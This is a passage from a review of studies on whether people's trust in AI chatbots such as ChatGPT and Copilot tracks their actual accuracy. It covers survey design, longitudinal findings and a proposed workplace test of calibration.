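For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on separate sliders. They hardly distinguished the three, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This may mean that a poll question about trust in a specific prediction measures nearly the same thing as one about accuracy. It may also mean that people who face three similar sliders 15 times in a row set them all to about the same position. In Warren and colleagues' survey, by contrast, regular AI users gave chatbots different average ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

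### Following the same people for longer

A one-time survey can't show how experience changes trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who said they had a better understanding of language models trusted it less. Frequent users may trust it more because students who had bad experiences stopped using it, so researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who stop.

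*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month as they discussed news claims with an AI. Their rate of agreement with it in conversation rose from about 21% to 28.5%, while a measure of their independent thinking didn't change. That suggests growing reliance, but more agreement is good if the AI is usually right and they had doubted it too much before.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. In the last survey, 48% of answers to the hardest maths problem were correct, but the share of people who believed their answer was correct was about 35 percentage points higher.

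This is weak evidence about learning. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people left and others joined between surveys, so changes in the averages may partly reflect changes in who answered. The study had no comparison group without AI. Only respondents who had used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought their solution was right, so the figures for belief and accuracy may not cover exactly the same people. These respondents were also judging their own finished solutions, not ChatGPT's reliability in general.

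Workplace studies can more easily follow the same people over time. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a US state transport department before they got Microsoft's Copilot and again eight weeks later, asking about trust, usefulness, ease of use and whether they intended to use it. Their answers can show whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it moved closer to Copilot's accuracy. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system although they recognised its imperfections. That could be good calibration or growing complacency, depending on how often the system was right.

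An employer could test whether trust moves towards reliability with experience by asking staff each month how many of an assistant's last 100 answers they think were correct, and having experts grade a random sample of those answers. If the employer then sent the grades to a randomly chosen half of the staff, comparing the two halves would show whether feedback improves calibration in ordinary work, as it did with students in a laboratory.
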